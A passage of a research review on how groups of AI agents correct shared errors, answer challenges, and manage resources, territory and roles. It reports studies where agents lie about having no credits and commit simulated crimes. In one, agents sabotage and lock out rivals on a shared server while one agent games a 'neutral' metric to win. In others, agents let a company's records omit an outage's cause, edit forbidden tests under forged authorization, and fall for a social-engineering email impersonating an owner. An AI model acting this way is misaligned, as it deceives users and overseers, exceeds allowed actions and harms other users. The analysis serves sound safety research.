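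If two agents each accept 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors (*ρ*) is 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering *ρ* to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while halving each agent's error rate and leaving *ρ* at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%. In this example, a team would gain more from better checkers than from more varied ones.

Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern in 15 open models. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, the correlation fell but the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Both methods read the models' judgements from their internal activity, so the figures for written answers could differ.

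Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole group fails together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all of them missed the same 17. That rate of 5.2% is about two and a half times what the pairwise correlations predicted. The estimate rests on few problems, and mistakes in the answer key would produce the same result. If the models were wrong, no vote among them could have got those problems right, though they might have noticed an error if their answers differed.

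These shared errors may not disappear as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors. In one case, two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

Agents also share blind spots in practical work. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents that reviewed each other's code reduced the overall rate of security flaws by up to half, but some types of flaw became more common from one round to the next. After the reviewers judged the code ready for use, they missed flaws that the programming agent put back in. Several models had the same weak points, such as code that lets an attacker redirect visitors to another website.

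A group can find some shared errors without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about opposite claims separately, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, this test caught 30% to 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted in their written answers. It can't catch a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one.

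### Two agents that confirmed each other

In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave a small number of agents email, chat accounts, long-term memory and control of their own computers, and invited twenty researchers to try to break them. Two of the agents, Doug and Mira, ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and belonged to a researcher called Andy. Another researcher emailed them both, claiming to be the real Andy, saying that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts, and asking them to stop listening to the "fake" Andy.

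Both agents refused and described the email as an attempt to manipulate them. They then looked for confirmation on Discord, where Andy's account replied, "I am still me, your creator." Both treated this as proof, but a thief who controlled the account would have said much the same thing, so the reply was weak evidence.

The agents discussed the email with each other, and one remarked that the other had "caught it too" and called this "good redundancy". But their agreement added very little evidence, because both ran on the same model and relied on the same Discord account, and neither questioned the other's reasoning.

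Doug did recognise this kind of mistake when the sender made it. When the sender offered other proof of identity, such as photographs, Doug objected, "You're offering authentication methods you control." The same objection applied to the Discord account if the story in the email was true.

The email was false, and an agent should not obey a stranger who claims to be its owner. So the agents made the right decision, but their check could not have revealed a mistake. They could have asked somebody else in the lab to speak to Andy in person, although Shapira and colleagues note that agents often have no way to reach a trusted person outside the accounts in question.

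On another occasion, Doug did notice a mistake by Mira. A researcher, Natalie, had separately asked each of them to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. After Andy reminded them to check their email, both posted summaries of their recent activity to a shared channel. Doug read Mira's summary and warned that Natalie had asked for "the exact same thing" and was probing what the agents had access to. Mira agreed and said it would stop complying with such requests.

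In this case, Doug had a discrepancy to notice because two copies of the same model had made different decisions. Andy's reminder also mattered, because until the two agents posted their summaries, neither could have known that Natalie had approached them both.

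## Whether agents answer a challenge and correct themselves

Doug's warning worked because Mira read it and responded. Agents rarely do this on Moltbook, the social network for agents. Zhang and colleagues compared Moltbook with human discussions on Reddit and concluded that agents on Moltbook are able to write corrections but rarely return to a discussion to do so.

### How agents take part in Moltbook

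Moltbook opened on January 28, 2026, and Meta bought it six weeks later. It works much like Reddit. Members post in communities on particular subjects, reply to posts and comments, and vote. People can read the site, but its rules allow only agents to post.

An owner signs an agent up for Moltbook by sending it a link to a file of instructions, as Willison (2026) describes in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*. The file also includes an instruction to add Moltbook to the agent's list of regular tasks. If at least four hours have passed since its last visit, the agent should download a second file from the site and follow the instructions in it. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, an assistant program that people install on their own computers. OpenClaw works through the task list on a timer called the heartbeat.

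The site shortened the interval to 30 minutes on February 5, according to Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026). *Form Without Function* describes a visit this way: the agent checks the feed, may comment on a post or write one of its own, and moves on. An agent could follow this routine for weeks without looking at the replies to anything it wrote.

An agent may not remember what it wrote. Zerhoudi and colleagues say that Moltbook agents have no lasting memory between sessions, whereas *When Agents Talk* (2026) lists a memory file among the standard files that give an agent continuity. Each may be true of some agents, since owners set up their agents differently.

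### From a challenge to a correction

Zhang and colleagues studied five communities from Moltbook's first three weeks and paired each with a Reddit community on the same or a similar subject, such as philosophy. They left out communities where five agents had written more than half of the replies to other comments. Most of the Reddit comments date from 2018 and 2019, before people could easily use chatbots to write them.

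On Reddit, an average of 66.3% of comments reply to another comment. On Moltbook only 6.4% do, and the rest reply directly to the original post. Agents on Moltbook therefore have few exchanges in which one could dispute what another commenter said.

The researchers then searched these replies for challenges, using phrases such as "source?", "that's wrong" and "disagree". A challenge drew at least one reply, from anyone, 58.8% of the time on Reddit and 1.8% on Moltbook. To find repairs, in which the challenged author clarifies or concedes a point, they searched that author's direct replies for phrases such as "I meant" or "fair point". They found such replies after 2.6% of challenges on Reddit and none on Moltbook. The Reddit figure is low partly because this search misses about half of all repairs.

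Finally, they checked whether the challenged author posted again anywhere in the discussion below the challenge. On Reddit, 40.9% did, compared with 1.2% on Moltbook. A longer exchange followed 38.5% of the challenges on Reddit and fewer than 0.1% of those on Moltbook.

Members of Moltbook's philosophy community, one of its most talkative, wrote 22,009 comments, of which 1,520 were replies to other comments. Of those replies, 171 contained a challenge phrase. Only two of the challenges received a follow-up, and neither follow-up contained a repair phrase.

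Zhang and colleagues found that agents on Moltbook almost never came back to a thread after either a challenge or an ordinary reply, so they were not avoiding criticism in particular. On Reddit, where the study matched each challenge with an ordinary reply from the same thread, people came back after 43.5% of the challenges and 37.4% of the ordinary replies. So most of the gap between the two sites arises because agents on Moltbook don't hold conversations the way people on Reddit do. Zerhoudi and colleagues found something similar across all of Moltbook over 40 days. Agents commented in 8.6% of the threads below their own posts, compared with the 30–40% that the paper cites for Reddit.

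### How reliable the comparison is

The phrase search works much less well on text written by agents. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 review a sample of the detected challenges, it classified 66% of those from Reddit as challenges, but only 22% of those from Moltbook. In one of the paper's examples, an agent praises an argument about human values, and another lists three things that "it implies", starting with advice to stop compressing values into clean rules. The paper presents this as an unanswered challenge, but it reads more like an elaboration. The search probably flagged it because "stop" was on the list of phrases.

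These false challenges lower Moltbook's measured reply rate, because an agent has no reason to defend itself against a comment that agrees with it. If every reply had gone to a real challenge, 8.4% of real challenges on Moltbook would have drawn a reply, compared with 89.2% on Reddit. Reddit's rate would then be about 11 times Moltbook's, instead of 33 times. Zhang and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the most ambiguous phrases. This reduced the number of Moltbook challenges from 1,006 to 231, but the challenged author still returned after 1.5% of them, compared with 44.5% on Reddit.

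To find repairs that contain none of the listed phrases, the researchers had two models read the discussion below each challenge and judge whether anybody had clarified, conceded, given evidence or otherwise engaged seriously with the criticism. GPT-5.4 found repairs after 2.4% of the Moltbook challenges and 47.4% of a sample from Reddit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was stricter and found them after 1.5% and 22.2%. Allowing for false challenges as before would raise GPT-5.4's figures to at most about 11% and 72%, still a large gap.

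A human annotator also read 55 of the clearer Moltbook challenges and found a repair after four of them. On the same 55, GPT-5.4 found three repairs and Claude found two, so the models probably weren't missing many. This check relies on one person's labels, because the researchers discarded a second annotator's labels after finding that the annotator had misunderstood the task.

Zhang and colleagues also counted full corrections, in which the challenged author returned, the exchange had at least two comments, and GPT-5.4 judged that the author had repaired the problem. Full corrections followed 34.4% of the challenges on Reddit and 0.4% (4 of 1,005) of those on Moltbook.

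Moltbook was only three weeks old, and users of a new forum might not yet be in the habit of discussion, so the researchers repeated the comparison with the first six months of each Reddit community. Replies to challenges were less common in those early months, at 38.8%, but 39.6% of challenged authors returned, almost the same share as later. This mostly answers the objection, though people who joined a new Reddit community may already have known the site, while Moltbook was new to everyone.

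### What agents do when they see the criticism

Agents that return after a challenge sometimes repair the problem. In a sample of 100 of the clearer Moltbook challenges, nine received any further comment, and the challenged author returned in eight of those nine. Both judges agreed that four of the eight authors made a real repair, for example by conceding a point and restating the claim. They also agreed that three did not. One of these three made a joke about a Unix error, one offered vague flattery, and one combined generic praise with self-promotion. The judges disagreed about the eighth author.

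Eight returns in 100 is well above the 1.5% that the paper reports for all the clearer challenges, and the paper does not explain the difference. Even 8% would be only a fifth of Reddit's rate. The claim that returning agents often repair well is weaker, because it depends on a few cases, two of which apparently involve the same agent. Agents may also have been more likely to return when they had something to say.

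Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test, called a capacity probe. They wrote five claims and a challenge to each, and asked a model to respond as the agent that had made the claim. The model played one of ten characters, who varied in how deferential or confident they were. In half of the runs, the model could read the challenge, and in the other half it saw only that a reply existed. Separately, half of the runs included the notification "Another user has replied to your post", and the others showed only the state of the thread. The researchers also varied whether the prompt suggested a longer exchange, but this made little difference.

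They collected 48,000 responses from four models and counted how many contained a repair phrase. The table gives averages over the three settings they used for the randomness of the models' output.

| Model | Challenge visible | Challenge hidden | Notified | Not notified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 8% | 26% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49% | 11% | 27% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% | 31% | 63% | 35% |
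| gpt-oss-20B | 52% | 42% | 56% | 38% |

Being able to read the challenge made a large difference to three of the models and a smaller one to gpt-oss-20B. A notification helped Qwen and gpt-oss-20B considerably and GPT-5.4 slightly, but Llama used fewer repair phrases when it was notified.

A notification alone is not enough, because an agent that knows only that somebody has replied can't tell whether to defend its claim, explain it or withdraw it. Judging from the averages, GPT-5.4 used a repair phrase at most 16% of the time when it received a notification but couldn't read the challenge. Some of those responses must have been apologies or thanks for a comment it had not seen.

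Zhang and colleagues also found that GPT-5.4 was reacting to the disagreement rather than to the extra text. When they replaced the challenge with a friendly comment of the same length on the same topic, the share of responses with a repair phrase fell from 40.9% to 7.3%, about the same as when the model saw no comment.

The probe measured wording, though, and a model can write "good point" without changing anything. The researchers also supplied the claims, so no model had to give up a belief it had formed itself or already acted on. The probe therefore shows that models produce the language of repair when they read a challenge, but not that they revise the belief.

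### Whether the platform is to blame

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the failure comes mainly from how the platform and its agents are set up, and less from what the models can do. The probe supports part of this, because repair phrases were not rare when the challenge was visible, as they would have been if models read challenges and then ignored them.

But the probe doesn't test whether an agent will decide to go back to an old thread, which is the step where correction fails on Moltbook. The researchers prompted the model for a response every time. An agent is also almost certain to answer criticism better when it can read the criticism.

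According to the researchers, the condition most like Moltbook is when an agent revisits its thread and sees the challenge without having been notified. Judging from the averages, GPT-5.4 used a repair phrase roughly 40% of the time in that condition. If agents on Moltbook had often seen challenges this way, many more of them should have answered. It is more likely that most never reopened the thread, as one would expect from the heartbeat routine.

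Agents' responses to changes in the site's instructions also suggest that the routine matters. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived versions of the instruction files with agents' behavior before and after each change. Agents ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until it became an explicit step in the checklist they follow on each visit. Adding a step such as "read the replies to your last comments" might therefore bring more authors back, although a designer would still have to check that they did more than post a polite reply.

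After the site shortened the interval between agents' visits to 30 minutes, the share of posts that received any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0%, because agents wrote new posts faster than they commented on existing ones. The site was also growing quickly at the time, so the shorter interval may not be the only cause.

Agents in other settings do return to answer criticism. Agents on the OpenAI message board apologised for their false alarms, and Mira answered Doug. In both cases, the agents had a reason to keep reading the place where the criticism appeared, and their mistakes affected what others were doing. These cases count against the idea that agents in general don't answer criticism, and they fit Simon's suggestion that a pressing shared task makes agent groups livelier. But these are a few episodes from different models with different tools. A better test would put the same agents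 on two versions of a forum, one that shows them replies to their comments and one that doesn't, and give half the agents on each version a joint task.

### Whether conversation changes the agents

An agent that ignores a critic in public might still learn from the exchange, in which case its later posts should differ from its earlier ones. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for such changes in about 290,000 posts from Moltbook's first twelve days. They converted each post into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar content, and measured the distance between posts.

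Agents mostly kept writing about the same things. The earlier and later halves of each agent's posts differed only modestly, and the difference was smaller for the most active agents. The agents' posts did not shift in a common direction or toward the average of the whole site.

Li and colleagues then tested whether agents respond to votes. They took ten consecutive posts by an agent, picked out the three with the highest scores and the three with the lowest, and looked at the agent's next ten posts. Let *d*(*x*, *y*) be the distance between the average content of two sets of posts. The agent's net progress is

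*NP* = [*d*(next, low) − *d*(now, low)] − [*d*(next, high) − *d*(now, high)],

where "now" and "next" are the two sets of ten posts, and "low" and "high" are the least and most popular posts in the first set. *NP* is positive if the agent moves away from what did badly and toward what did well. In practice it was close to zero on average, and shuffling the scores at random gave almost the same results.

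Moltbook's upvotes gave agents little to learn from, so the behavior described above does not show that agents ignore good advice. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that more than half of posts received no upvotes and that the number of upvotes was almost unrelated to features such as a post's length or whether it contained a link.

Commenting on another agent's post had no measurable effect on what the commenting agent wrote later, either. Li and colleagues compared up to 20 of an agent's posts from before such a comment with up to 20 from after it. Any shift in content toward the post it had commented on was no larger than the shift they measured with random posts from the same day.

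This doesn't necessarily contradict the experiments on majority pressure, in which models readily adopted the views of others. In those experiments, the model answered immediately after reading the others' views. On Moltbook, the influence would have to last through many later posts, often in new sessions where the agent no longer has the exchange in its context. Other agents may be able to sway an agent's next reply without changing its later ones. That would hinder correction, since an agent could concede a mistake in one thread and repeat it in the next.

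The study is only indirect evidence about this, because it measured the topics agents write about, not their beliefs. An agent that stopped believing a false claim about batteries might keep writing about batteries, and its scores would hardly change. The study also didn't apply its measures to people, who may not change topics after one comment either.

### How much people steer the accounts

According to *When Agents Talk*, owners also write configuration files that specify an agent's beliefs, personality and rules for posting. A critic might persuade such an agent during one session, but the agent will read the same file again at the start of the next. The correction lasts only if the owner changes the file or has allowed the agent to change it. This rereading could explain much of the stability that Li and colleagues observed, though they attribute it to the underlying model or its initial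 prompt.

Huamani (2026) reported in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* that some people appeared to be posing as agents on Moltbook. A security flaw in the site's first days also let people post directly under any agent's name.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to estimate how many accounts people were steering. The method relies on the heartbeat, which should make an agent post at regular intervals unless a person steps in. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by their average. An account that always waits four hours scores 0, while one that waits one hour, one hour and then ten hours scores above 1. Li took a score below 0.5 as a sign that an agent was acting by itself and a score above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and 54.8% scored above 1.

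These percentages are not reliable. Li's draft from five days earlier put them at 26.5% and 36.8%, using a shorter period and accounts with as few as three posts. Irregular timing is also weak evidence that a person is running an account. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active accounts acted irregularly, but often with gaps of less than a minute. The busiest account typically left 0.012 seconds between actions, so a script was clearly running it.

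Li's main check was a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Accounts with irregular timing made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours, which Li takes as a sign that people were behind them. But Li contradicts this by saying that regular accounts had a high share over the next three days because they needed no manual reconnection and came back before the human operators. The early return of irregular accounts may show only that their owners were paying attention.

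Even so, human interference affects how to interpret the Moltbook results. Li found that four accounts, probably under common control, posted roughly a third of all comments in the first part of the study, nearly all on February 5. If similar floods of comments reached the communities Zhang and colleagues studied, they would have lowered the share of comments that reply to other comments. And if an owner told an agent to publish a post and then lost interest, the agent's failure to answer its critics is better evidence about the owner than about the model.

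## What agents protect: resources, territory and roles

An agent on Moltbook can ignore its critics without consequence because nothing it needs depends on them. But when agents share a budget or a server, one can ruin another's work. In OpenAI's July incident, agents used HOLD and VETO messages to protect their files, but the published accounts don't show anyone challenging the false belief about the scorer. This suggests that groups of agents generally police resources and roles but not beliefs. That claim would be wrong if agents also failed to protect shared resources, or if they challenged false statements as readily as thefts.

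### Shared resources

A well-known test is the simulated fishery in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Agents share a lake, and each decides every month how many tons of fish to catch. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's capacity. If a full lake holds 100 tons, the agents can together take 50 every month forever. If they take 60, the stock falls to 80 the next month and 40 the month after, which is too little for another catch of 60. So even a selfish agent should hold back if it cares about its long-term catch. Two other versions used a pasture and factory pollution. According to the summary in *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026), 43 of the 45 combinations of model and scenario ended in collapse.

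Newer models do better when there is enough for everybody. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a fishery where each of five agents needed seven tons a round to survive. The lake could sustain a catch of 50 tons a round, and the agents needed 35 in total. In 72.5% of runs, the lake lasted all 12 rounds with at least one agent alive. That share rose to 85% when the agents could write laws, as short programs, and vote on them. The share of runs in which nobody starved also rose, from 52.5% to 75%, but this increase is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The survival minimum makes this a different game from the 2024 one, so comparing their results gives only a rough idea of how much models have improved.

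Results varied by model. GPT-5.4 Mini kept all its agents alive in every run, with or without laws. Claude Haiku 4.5 never preserved the lake without laws, but with them it kept all its agents alive in four out of five runs. Mistral Large 3 always preserved the lake, but without laws some of its agents starved in every run, apparently because they caught too little.

When the lake shrank until it could sustain only 28 tons a round, most groups failed to preserve it. It lasted in 20% of runs without laws and 25% of runs with them. Letting the models reason at length raised the share of runs without starvation from 2.5% to 27.5%, but all of those runs involved removing members from the group. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites other experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably produce cooperation.

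*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied resources that people might soon share through their agents. It compared one agent that served every user with a team of agents, one per user, that could message each other. The table shows results for two Claude models.

| Shared resource | What the score measures | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
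|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code | Value of merged code, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patients booked in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |
| Group order or booking | Runs that honored one user's particular request | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |

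On the computing budget, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen for Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This could be diffusion of responsibility, since no agent had the job of deciding whose work mattered most. When the researchers added a lead agent and told it to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent.

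Models also differed in how often they interfered with other agents' jobs. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank a colleague's job without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Runs with this interference usually produced more value than other runs of the same scenario. Interfering may therefore save budget that the group would otherwise waste, but harm another agent's user.

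In the group orders, 65% to 77% of runs, depending on the model, included at least one edit that went against the user's request. The agent placing the order often had not read that request. Another agent had sent it in at least 94% of completed runs, but it was in the ordering agent's context in only 47% to 67%. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs, while simply rerunning them fixed 46%.

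### Territory

To create a conflict, Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program on the same server, each in a different language. At first, none of the copies knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down each other's programs, locked each other out, and disguised their own software so that it would survive. Their assumption was false, because each agent was only following its own user's instructions.

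The oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, mostly ended the conflict by force or never settled it. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, but that figure overstates how peaceful it was, because in some runs a Mythos agent locked the others out before negotiating.

In many of the successful runs, the agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a human to decide. These agents corrected a false belief, and the fight over the server helped by giving each of them a strong reason to find out what the others wanted, which the others could tell it. But Anthropic counted truces rather than changes of belief, and agents could agree to stop fighting while still suspecting each other.

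In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled who owned the program with a contest to see whose version performed best. The agent working in the language Rust helped choose the test. It looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favor Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". It won, and the other agents accepted defeat and stopped following their own users' instructions.

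Agents can also avoid such conflicts by staying away from each other's work. When Anthropic had groups of agents build a computer game, those running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly kept to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and got most of their changes accepted. Working in separate files probably also makes agents less likely to see each other's mistakes.

### Crimes and lies in simulated cities

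In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) let ten agents live in each of five simulated cities for up to 15 days. Four cities each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. The agents needed credits to restore their energy and died if it ran out. They could steal, punch each other and burn buildings, although the rules forbade it. They could also pass laws or expel a member if 70% of them agreed.

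The company behind the project gives the number of crimes in Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, a shorter account of the same study.

| City | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |

These numbers come from one run per city, and Akkil and colleagues count only 237 crimes in the mixed city when they break them down by agent. They say repeated runs had different numbers but similar overall outcomes. The Grok agents died within about four days. The GPT-5-mini agents were peaceful but failed to do what they needed to survive.

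The cities had a police station where agents could file complaints, but according to Hyland-Wood and colleagues, complaints had no effect. Some agents retaliated instead. Kade, an agent running on Claude, committed no crimes in the Claude city. In the mixed city, an agent called Flora burned Kade's home twice and the library twice. Kade then threatened Flora and stole from it twice.

Disputes about facts are much harder to find. The best candidate is the "Falsifiability Standard", a law requiring public research claims to be testable, which the Claude agents passed on their first day. But the constitution that the researchers had given every city already required an artifact or a repeatable demonstration for any claim of discovery to count. The Claude agents also cast 98% of their 332 votes in favor of proposals.

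The law did not stop agents from lying. Akkil and colleagues checked suspicious messages against the record of credits and confirmed that 18 messages in the Claude city were lies, the most of any city. In nearly all of them, an agent that still had credits said it had none and asked for help. There were fewer than 18 separate lies, because the same plea sent to five agents counted five times. In another 11 messages, Claude agents planned to spread false claims as experiments on the other residents.

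Each agent's prompt listed the other residents' credits in broad brackets, so some recipients may have had a clue that a plea was false. Akkil and colleagues checked the lies against the record but do not report whether any recipient questioned them.

In the other cities, agents made claims about who had committed a crime. One complaint in the Gemini city correctly accused an agent of theft and arson. Another denied that an agent called Spark had ever stolen anything, but the logs show that it had. This false denial is one of the clearest cases of an agent disputing a fact. In the Grok city, an agent complained that another's whispers "dodge verification", but it was punching the other agent at the time and did not say which claim was false.

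### What happens when agents can enforce the rules

Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the simulated city and added enforcement. They ran 79 simulations of two or three days each, using ten Grok agents. They designed the enforcement software, which gives them an interest in the result, but they registered their hypotheses in advance and published their data.

In some simulations, the software, rather than the agents, did the policing. It checked every action against a shared record and blocked any crime. In the 18 runs that used the strictest rules, it blocked all 341 attempts.

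Other simulations let crimes happen and relied on agents to report them. When agents had to walk to the police station, they filed 43 reports for 267 crimes in one version and 11 for 260 in another. When they could report from anywhere, they filed about one report for every three crimes. In a comparison group where reports had no consequences, they filed three for 191 crimes. Agents will therefore police theft and intimidation to some extent, but they do so less when reporting takes even a little effort.

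Even when proof was certain, agents reported too few crimes to outweigh what offenders gained. An act of intimidation earned 80 points of influence, and the offender lost 210 if a report was proven. Agents would have had to report more than 38% (80/210) of these acts for the average punishment to exceed the gain, but they reported about 33%.

Punishment had little effect on the main offender, an agent called Anchor. In the simulations where agents could report from anywhere, Anchor committed 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 punishments. Its instructions were to "manufacture productive conflict", and it treated being reported as more conflict. Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them. A population without such an agent might police itself better.

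The last set of simulations came closest to testing whether agents would drop a false belief about their own institutions. The agents belonged to three organisations, one of which ran the city's records. They read in their prompts that the system blocked crimes and that the record would prove any reported crime. In five runs this was false because the organisation running the records let its own agents commit 71 crimes, rejected all 42 complaints about them, and accepted 55 false reports against innocent agents.

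The victims had evidence that the system did not work as described, but they kept using it. Agents from the two honest organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second. They rarely tried to retaliate, and no agent proposed expelling any member of the cheating organisation. Two days may have been too short for them to see the pattern. These measures also can't show whether an agent suspected the organisation and told others.

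### Roles

Agents can protect their roles by doing only what their job description covers. In *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, published on Strange Loop Canon, Rohit Krishnan describes how this led a simulated company to give a false account of its mistake. Five agents ran operations, finance, customer relations, engineering and compliance at the company, which had left a medical client without service during a delay that involved a decision to hold an approval.

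The finance agent wrote about "release timing" and left out the decision. The engineering agent read this and described a sequence of releases without mentioning a hold. The operations agent then marked the job as being monitored. Each note was reasonable for the role that produced it, but by the sixth round the company's records no longer contained the cause. They also showed that the clock for compensating the client had stopped, although the outage had lasted long enough to require a credit and a review.

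Each agent kept the part of the story that concerned its own function, and the next agent had only that part to work from. The real cause could be lost this way without any agent lying or even making a factual error. If each retelling had a 70% chance of keeping the cause, it would survive three retellings about a third of the time.

Loss of information can't be the whole explanation, though. In the fifth round, all five agents received decisive evidence of what had happened, but they wrote five more reports without correcting the record. Krishnan suggests that the agents preferred to stick to their own accounts and would not take initiative beyond their roles. A single agent given the same scenario did not drift from the facts.

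This is one author's test, and the post doesn't give the number of runs or how often the team failed. Krishnan also had to search for a scenario that produced the effect. The agents stayed accurate when the situation looked like an obvious cover-up, when serious evidence was visible early, and when their prompts told them to revise outdated explanations. They also stayed accurate in several attempts where every role could read the same lasting document.

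A single agent has no separate role to defend and also sees all the information, so comparing it with the group mixes two effects. The success of the shared document suggests that access to information matters a great deal. To separate the effects, Krishnan could give five agents the same split information without assigning them roles, and see whether they still lost track of the cause.

### Whether agents neglect beliefs in particular

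Teams of agents wasted most of a computing budget, emptied lakes and left most crimes unreported. They also sometimes corrected a belief, as when Anthropic's agents realised that their rivals were not hostile. It is therefore an overstatement to say that agents police resources but not beliefs.

A better explanation, which also fits the July incident, is that agents respond to losses they can see. A false belief may cause no visible loss, even when it is about a resource. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two servers. One server had failed and recovered, but an outdated report still listed it as down. In one experiment, the agents had previously used only the other server. Two models made 1,152 choices and never tried the recovered server, with or without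 a reminder about the report's timestamps. Because they believed it was down, they never collected the evidence that it was working.

They gave up the belief when they saw that somebody else had succeeded. The researchers made one agent use the recovered server and showed the others a record of its success. All nine remaining Claude Haiku 5.5 agents then switched to it, which created a new problem. If *m* agents choose the recovered server and *b* choose the other, they complete

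min(*m*, 6) + min(*b*, 2)

jobs in that round, because the servers can handle six and two. Seven agents on one and two on the other would have finished eight jobs. With all nine on the recovered server, they finished six. Unlike the OpenAI agents in July, these agents corrected a false belief and then coordinated badly.

Rehm's fishery offers more evidence that visibility matters. Agents passed a law 8% of the time when it would immediately remove a member and the ballot named the victim, but 55% of the time when it would remove somebody only in a future crisis. Showing voters the full program did not close the gap, even though most of them described the removal in their own words. They may have had a good reason to treat the laws differently, since a future crisis might never come. But agents that react mainly to immediate harm could also ignore a false belief until it has done damage.

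None of these studies measured how agents police both acts and beliefs in the same society. Akkil and colleagues counted crimes and confirmed lies, but not how often other agents challenged the lies. Hyland-Wood and colleagues counted reports of crimes but did not measure misleading messages. Paliskara and colleagues counted takeovers in the computing budget and, in the group orders, unsupported claims about people. More than half of the Claude teams' group-order runs contained such a claim, but the study does not report how often other agents disputed these claims.

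Researchers could test this directly in the simulated city. One agent would either steal a credit from another or get it by falsely claiming to have none. The victim would lose the same amount either way, and the researchers could give it equally clear evidence of what happened. If agents still reported the theft more often than the lie, they would be neglecting false claims for some reason other than how hard lies are to notice.

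## Whether agents object to harmful ideas and conduct

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so an agent might object to a harmful proposal even if it wouldn't challenge a false claim. It can also often recognise harm from the proposal alone, whereas checking a fact may take evidence it doesn't have.

### Harm compared with error

Models give in to their peers more readily when the peers call something unsafe than when they call it safe. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, asked six small open models to label items, such as requests to a chatbot, as safe or unsafe. They compared each model's answer when six invented peers abstained with its answer when all six took the opposite view. Models that had said "safe" switched to "unsafe" 75.3% of the time, but those that had said "unsafe" switched to "safe" only 16.8% of the time.

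A group would therefore have trouble persuading most of these models that something they consider harmful is fine, although one small Qwen model readily followed its peers whether they called something safe or unsafe. The same caution lets false alarms spread. When the peers wrongly called harmless items unsafe, a majority of the six models flagged every one of them, including a question about how best to gut a fish.

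An agent that calls a plan unsafe may also still carry it out. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether bad aims from one session carry over through an agent's memory and affect its actions in a later one. This happened in 58% of runs across ten models. The rate was 48% for harmful aims and 68% for merely undesirable ones, so safety training may help somewhat, though the two sets of scenarios could differ in other ways.

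Recent models can resist a peer's bad example. Zhang (2026), in *The Troy Moment*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash programming tasks in which they could pass a faulty test only by editing it, which their instructions forbade. In 104 runs, the agent read that a peer had edited the test, and in about half of these it also read that nobody had punished the peer. No agent copied the peer, even in the 30 runs where the instructions didn't warn against treating a peer's behavior as permission. When a forged message said that a human had authorized the edit, agents made it in 3 of 52 runs, and in one of those 3 the agent immediately reversed it.

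By contrast, some of the OpenAI agents in July reasoned that they should continue the attack because their peers had already begun it, as Anderson notes. The agents in *The Troy Moment* had only read about one peer, whereas those in July were working alongside hundreds of others. The temptation to edit the test in *The Troy Moment* may also have been weak, since no agent did so in the 46 runs without a message about peers or permission.

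### Warnings on Moltbook

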